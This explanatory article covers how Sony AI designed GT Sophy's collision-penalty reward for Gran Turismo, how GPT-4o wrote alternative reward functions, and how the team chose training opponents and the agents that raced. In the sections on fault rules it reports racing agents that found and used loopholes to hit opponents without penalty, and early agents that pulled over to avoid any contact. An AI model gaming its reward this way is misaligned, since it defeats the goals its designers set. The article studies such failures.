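Ma and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace the expert who writes the reward. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a description of the data available from the game and a one-sentence goal of winning races while following the rules and being a good sport. GPT-4o then wrote ten reward functions in code, including the weights. The system trained a separate agent on each of five of these functions, and a second model, GPT-4.1, compared the agents' driving in pairs to choose the best. One of the researchers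 commented on the chosen agent, and GPT-4o used the comments to write the next set of functions.

The team ran this process ten times, with four rounds in each. They tested the final agents on Maggiore, starting each one last in a field of 20. An agent was automatically ranked last if its time off course or in contact with other cars exceeded limits taken from the worst figures among five GT Sophy agents. All ten final agents stayed within the limits, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. The best ended an average of 243 metres from the leading car, compared with 318 metres for GT Sophy and 549 for a human expert.

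GPT-4o mostly chose the same kinds of terms as Sony's engineers. All 200 of GPT-4o's reward functions analysed covered progress, track limits and collisions, and 91% penalized jerky driving. Only 15.5% included a bonus for crossing the finish line. GT Sophy's reward had been public since 2022, so GPT-4o may have learned from it, and the agreement isn't fully independent evidence that the engineers chose well.

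The weights were harder to get right. By adjusting only the weights of the generated functions, the researchers could make nearly all of them agree almost perfectly with the best one on a set of recorded laps. They then retrained agents using the adjusted versions of two poor functions. One agent improved, while the other finished higher but collided more, so even close agreement on recorded laps didn't guarantee the same behaviour after training.

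Human feedback mattered most for how cleanly the agents drove. When a language model gave the feedback instead of a researcher, only three of the ten final agents stayed within the limits for collisions and time off course, although one of the ten still beat GT Sophy.

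## How was sportsmanship written into GT Sophy's reward?

Sony's engineers wanted GT Sophy to avoid collisions that stewards would blame on it, but the game reports only that two cars have touched. The reward function they settled on penalizes GT Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it, and adds further penalties for kinds of contact that are usually GT Sophy's fault. The team reached this design in the last week before GT Sophy's first races against top drivers, after several other rules had failed.

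### The agent that pulled over

The simplest rule penalizes any contact with another car. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes early tests in which agents trained this way raced some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo. The agents were sometimes too cautious, braking near other cars and giving way when one approached, which opponents could have learned to exploit.

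One cause was that the penalty also covered collisions the opponents caused. Suppose the agent holds its line through a corner and an opponent dives to the inside and hits it. A steward would penalize the opponent, but the reward function penalizes the agent as if it had been at fault. An agent can cause fewer collisions by driving better, but the surest way to avoid being hit is to stay away from other cars.

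To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove on alone. GT Sophy's reward included nothing for winning, so a car driving alone in last place received the same progress reward as one driving alone in first. But with GT Sophy's discount factor, standing still for five seconds loses about 40% of the return from progress, so the expected collision penalties must have been larger than that. The agent that Fuchs and colleagues trained with a fixed wall penalty had stopped for a similar reason.

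### Rules for fault and their loopholes

The team then tried to penalize the agent only for collisions it caused. They considered training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict which car, if either, was to blame, but they didn't have enough labelled collisions. Alisa Devlic, a researcher on the project, recalled in a Sony AI retrospective that they had neither precise rules nor a dataset to learn from, because stewards decide each case after watching a replay.

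Wurman and colleagues wrote rules by hand, using the few examples they had and what stewards told them. Every version left some way to hit an opponent without a penalty, and the agents learned to use it. When the team tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

Sony hasn't published these rules or the loopholes in them, but a made-up rule shows how the problem arises. Suppose the car behind is always at fault in a rear-end collision. The agent could then push an opponent off the road from the side without penalty. It could also brake sharply in front of an opponent, who would hit it and be judged at fault. The passing reward encourages both tactics, because the agent gains ground when an opponent slides off the track or has to slow down.

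A rule that matches stewards' decisions in 95% of ordinary collisions can still fail, because training shifts the agent's behaviour towards collisions in the other 5% that bring an advantage and no penalty. A classifier might have had the same weakness even with plenty of data, since the agent would have had millions of attempts at finding misclassified collisions.

Just over a week before the first event, the team raced its latest agents against drivers at Polyphony Digital. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked too aggressively when opponents tried to pass. The drivers said stewards would throw these agents out of a real event for poor sportsmanship.

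### Three penalties added together

In the remaining week, the engineers changed the reward and trained a new batch of agents. The new collision penalty was the sum of up to three terms, each with its own weight.

The any-collision penalty is −1 for every step in which the agent touches at least one other car. Fault and speed make no difference.

The rear-end penalty applies when the agent touches a car that is ahead of it. For each such car, it is

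−‖v − vᵢ‖²,

where v is the agent's velocity and vᵢ is the opponent's. The penalty quadruples when the difference in speed doubles. Wurman and colleagues added it because running into the back of a car is a common way to make its driver lose control, and stewards often penalize it.

The unsporting-collision penalty is another −1, used only on Sarthe. It applies if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes an opponent on a straight. It also applies to any collision in a curve, unless an opponent rear-ended the agent.

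*Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) reuses GT Sophy's reward in experiments on how agents store and replay their experience. For Sarthe, it gives weights of 4 for any collision, 0.1 for rear-ending, 5 for an unsporting collision and 1 per metre of progress. Any collision therefore reduces the reward by as much as losing 4 metres of progress.

Suppose the agent is on a straight at Sarthe and runs into the back of a car travelling 10 metres per second (36 km/h) more slowly. The any-collision penalty is 4, and the rear-end penalty is 0.1 × 10² = 10. The unsporting-collision penalty adds 5, for a total of 19. The table compares this with other collisions, each lasting one step (a tenth of a second).

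| Collision | Any collision | Rear-end | Unsporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hits the back of a car on a straight, 36 km/h faster | 4 | 10 | 5 | 19 |
| The same, 72 km/h faster | 4 | 40 | 5 | 49 |
| Agent sideswipes a car just behind it on a straight | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| A car just behind the agent turns into its side in a curve | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| An opponent hits the back of the agent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

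(These figures assume that velocity is in metres per second. Wurman and colleagues don't state the unit, and in km/h the rear-end penalty in the top row would be about 130.)

The penalties only roughly match fault. In the curve, the other driver caused the collision, but the agent loses as much as it would for a deliberate sideswipe. The agent also loses 4 when an opponent hits it from behind, although a steward would usually blame the opponent.

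### How the any-collision penalty closes loopholes

The earlier rules failed because some collisions went unpenalized. With the any-collision term, every collision receives a penalty of at least 4, including those that the other two terms miss. The engineers no longer had to define fault exactly, because a mistake in the unsporting rule now only switches the penalty between 4 and 9.

With a penalty of 4, some collisions can still increase the agent's total reward. If the agent is on a straight, 5 metres behind an opponent but overlapping it, it could shove the opponent off the road and end up 20 metres ahead. The passing reward has a weight of 0.5 on Sarthe, so this gain of 25 metres earns 12.5 before discounting. The penalty is slightly over 9 if the contact lasts one step, which leaves the agent with a net gain as long as it loses little speed, but a second step raises the penalty to over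 18, more than the agent earns. In practice, a collision also puts the agent at risk of spinning or hitting a wall, which probably deters it more than the penalty does.

None of the three terms covers blocking without contact, which was half of the complaint in the failed test. The passing reward encourages the agent to defend its position. The any-collision penalty discourages dangerous blocking only because such blocking can cause collisions.

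Both problems depend on how heavily the reward weights collisions relative to overtaking. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a way to set these weights from human judgements. Experts watched videos of 79 Gran Turismo 7 races where an agent started last and chased 19 other cars for three laps. They ranked the races in small groups from most aggressive to most timid. A learning program then adjusted the weights to make the rewards collected in the races match the experts' order as closely as possible. This partly avoids the shortage of labels that had ruled out the classifier, because experts can rank whole races without deciding who was at fault in each collision.

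### Why the agent no longer avoided other cars

The team brought back the any-collision penalty even though it had made the early agents timid. Sony AI attributes its return to better driving around other cars and better training opponents since the early tests.

Skill matters because the expected penalty for driving close to another car is the collision penalty multiplied by the chance of a collision. Suppose an overtaking move earns 30 and a collision subtracts 100, including lost progress. An agent that collides in 40% of its attempts loses 10 on average and should stay back, while one that collides in 5% gains 25 and should attack. The same reward function can therefore lead agents to stay back early in a project and attack later, when they collide less often.

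GT Sophy's driving improved partly because the team used larger networks, a better learning algorithm and practice scenarios for difficult situations. The team also changed how the agent observed other cars. In one early version, the game measured the distance to opponents along up to two dozen lines spreading out from the agent's car. A car could sit unseen between two lines, and the distances didn't directly show whether a car was braking. Another version divided the area around the agent into a grid, but a car moving slightly across a cell's edge could abruptly change the network's output.

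The final version gave the agent two lists of nearby cars, one for those ahead and one for those behind, each sorted by distance. Each entry included the car's position, velocity and acceleration. This lets an agent react when the car in front starts to brake, which is when rear-end collisions are most likely.

Sony AI illustrates the result with an example from the October event, when GT Sophy was side by side with an opponent on a straight. Its value function predicted a high return for driving straight on, even when the researchers moved the two cars closer together in the data, but a sharply lower return for steering into the opponent. An agent that avoided any risk of contact would have assigned a low value to being side by side.

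The size of the penalty still mattered once the agent drove better. On Sarthe, where the cars are fastest, Wurman and colleagues found that simply raising the any-collision penalty made the agent very timid, so they added the unsporting-collision penalty there. Raising the any-collision weight from 4 to 9 would have punished a sideswipe on a straight as heavily as adding the new penalty did, but it would also have more than doubled the penalty for being hit from behind.

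### Training against polite and aggressive opponents

GT Sophy trained against a mixture of the game's built-in drivers and agents from earlier experiments. To test the effect of this choice, the team trained five agents from scratch against each of three different populations of opponents. Four copies of each agent then raced four copies of the October GT Sophy in ten seven-lap races on Sarthe. The team measured the average score, where 19.5 would be a tie, and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough count of collisions that might have led to a penalty.

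| Training opponents | Team score | Questionable collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | Best | Fewest |
| Built-in drivers only | Middling | Many |
| Earlier agents prone to causing accidents | Uncompetitive | Avoided other cars |

Sony AI explains that the built-in drivers behaved too much alike. An agent that had trained only against them hadn't learned to drive around anyone else, so it caused many collisions when it raced GT Sophy. The built-in drivers were also relatively slow, so racing them gave little practice against a car of equal speed that defends its position.

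Agents that trained against accident-prone opponents developed what Sony AI calls "learned helplessness". Driving near another car often led to a collision whatever they did, so they learned to keep away. The any-collision penalty probably contributed, because it penalized them for accidents their opponents caused. The early agents had also been timid, but that was partly because they lacked skill.

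According to Sony AI, the groups differed only in their opponents, so the same penalties led to reckless, avoidant or well-judged driving depending on who the agent had practised against. The evidence is limited because the test opponents were copies of GT Sophy, which drives more predictably than a human, and because the collision count came from an automatic rule rather than from stewards.

### Choosing the agents that raced

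Training produced thousands of saved versions of GT Sophy, and the last one wasn't necessarily the best. After an agent stops improving overall, its behaviour still varies from one saved version to the next. One version might be slightly better at overtaking on a straight but slightly worse in a chicane.

Good conduct can fluctuate in the same way. *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* shows this for the off-course penalty, in an experiment with cars driving alone on Maggiore. As the agents improved, they seldom left the track, so their training data contained few examples of the penalty. Some versions then began cutting corners again until they relearned it. Late in training, about 25% of the saved versions left the track during a three-lap test. The figure fell to 11% when the researchers stored examples of leaving the track separately, so that they always appeared in training.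 Collisions also become rarer as an agent improves, so a version picked at random could have partly forgotten how to avoid them.

Wurman and colleagues chose the October agents in several stages:

1. Each saved version drove a race against other programs. The team kept those with the best combinations of lap time, few collisions and few departures from the track.
2. The remaining versions went through a series of set tests, such as race starts and overtaking in a slipstream.
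3. A committee of people studied the rankings, charts and videos, and picked a small group that looked both competitive and well behaved.
4. These versions raced each other in pairs, and the committee chose those most likely to beat the humans while incurring few penalties.
5. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced against the finalists, and their opinions influenced the final choice.

At the start at Sarthe, all eight cars accelerate from a standstill and soon reach a tight chicane together. Eight GT Sophy cars could get through it fairly smoothly, but with humans in the field the cars always bumped each other a good deal. The engineers tried many variations of the reward function to find an agent that started in a way the test drivers would accept and didn't lose too many places. In October they used this agent for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive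 one.

Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in front collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place before recovering to win. The same drivers raced again immediately afterwards, with the starting agent in control for the whole race. The results were similar, so the agent with the more acceptable starts performed nearly as well, at least in that one race.

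### The races of July and October 2021

Gran Turismo's *Race Together* lists the same three races for both events, with four laps on Seaside, six on Maggiore and seven on Sarthe. The first event took place on 2 July and the rematch on 21 October.

| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy's score | 70 | 104 |
| Humans' score | 86 | 52 |
| GT Sophy's penalties for contact | Two, and one warning | Two on Sarthe |
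| Humans' penalties for contact | One | One on Sarthe, and two warnings |

In July, GT Sophy finished first in two of the three races but lost the event because of the race on Sarthe, which counted double. Sony AI attributes that defeat to GT Sophy's weak tactics when racing among several cars at high speed. In October, GT Sophy took the top two places in all three races. The Sarthe race had the most incidents of the three, and drivers on both sides also received small penalties there for leaving the track.

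Peter Wurman, who managed the project, later called GT Sophy "the first real AI that we could call a good sport", which is a stronger claim than the penalties support. On both occasions, stewards penalized GT Sophy for contact at least as often as the humans, but never disqualified it. With so few incidents, the difference between the two teams could easily be due to chance. The comparison with the failed test in June is more informative, because those agents had seemed likely to be disqualified.

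GT Sophy was much more competitive in the October event than in the July one, and it received no more penalties for contact on Sarthe in October than it had in the whole July event. In the 111 days between the events, the team enlarged the network, improved the training and the opponents, and made small changes to the reward, so the results don't show which of these helped most.

### How much of the good conduct came from the reward?

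The collision penalties were necessary for sportsmanlike racing. Wurman and colleagues trained some agents without the any-collision penalty and others with no collision penalties at all, then raced them on Sarthe against copies of the October version of GT Sophy. Both kinds were notably more aggressive than GT Sophy, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. Agents that lacked only the any-collision penalty were still penalized for rear-end and unsporting collisions, so penalizing the worst collisions wasn't enough.

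The penalties may also have reduced collisions more than the choice of opponents did. The chart of agents trained without some or all of the penalties runs to 120 questionable collisions, while the one for the three opponent populations runs to only 50. Both used the same kind of test, so this rough comparison suggests that the worst agents without penalties caused more collisions than the worst agents with poorly chosen opponents.

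The choice of opponents mattered more for the balance between clean driving and speed. With suitable penalties but the wrong opponents, an agent could still be too aggressive, or too timid to win. The engineers couldn't have corrected both faults by changing the any-collision penalty, because a higher penalty would have worsened the timidity and a lower one the aggression.

The effect of selecting the final agents is harder to judge. In the opponent experiment, the team used the final version from each training run instead of hand-picking agents. Those trained against the normal mixture of opponents still did well, so GT Sophy's good conduct didn't depend entirely on finding a rare well-behaved version. But the first chicane at Sarthe shows that agents can drive cleanly among themselves and still bump into humans, which only the tests with human drivers could reveal. No unselected agent raced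 in either event, so the results don't show how much difference the selection made.

The reward may not have been the only cause of the improvement in the week before the July event. Within a few days, the engineers changed the reward and other training settings, trained new agents and selected the best through rigorous tests. Sony AI says the reward was the main change, but the tests also checked specifically for good conduct.

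People's judgements of sportsmanship also entered the training through the choice of opponents. A referee in *Peer Review File* quotes an early draft in which the team says it chose opponents from earlier experiments that did not drive in an unsportsmanlike way. Those opponents had learned from earlier versions of the reward. GT Sophy's reward function never fully defined sportsmanship, so the agent learned some of it by practising against these opponents.
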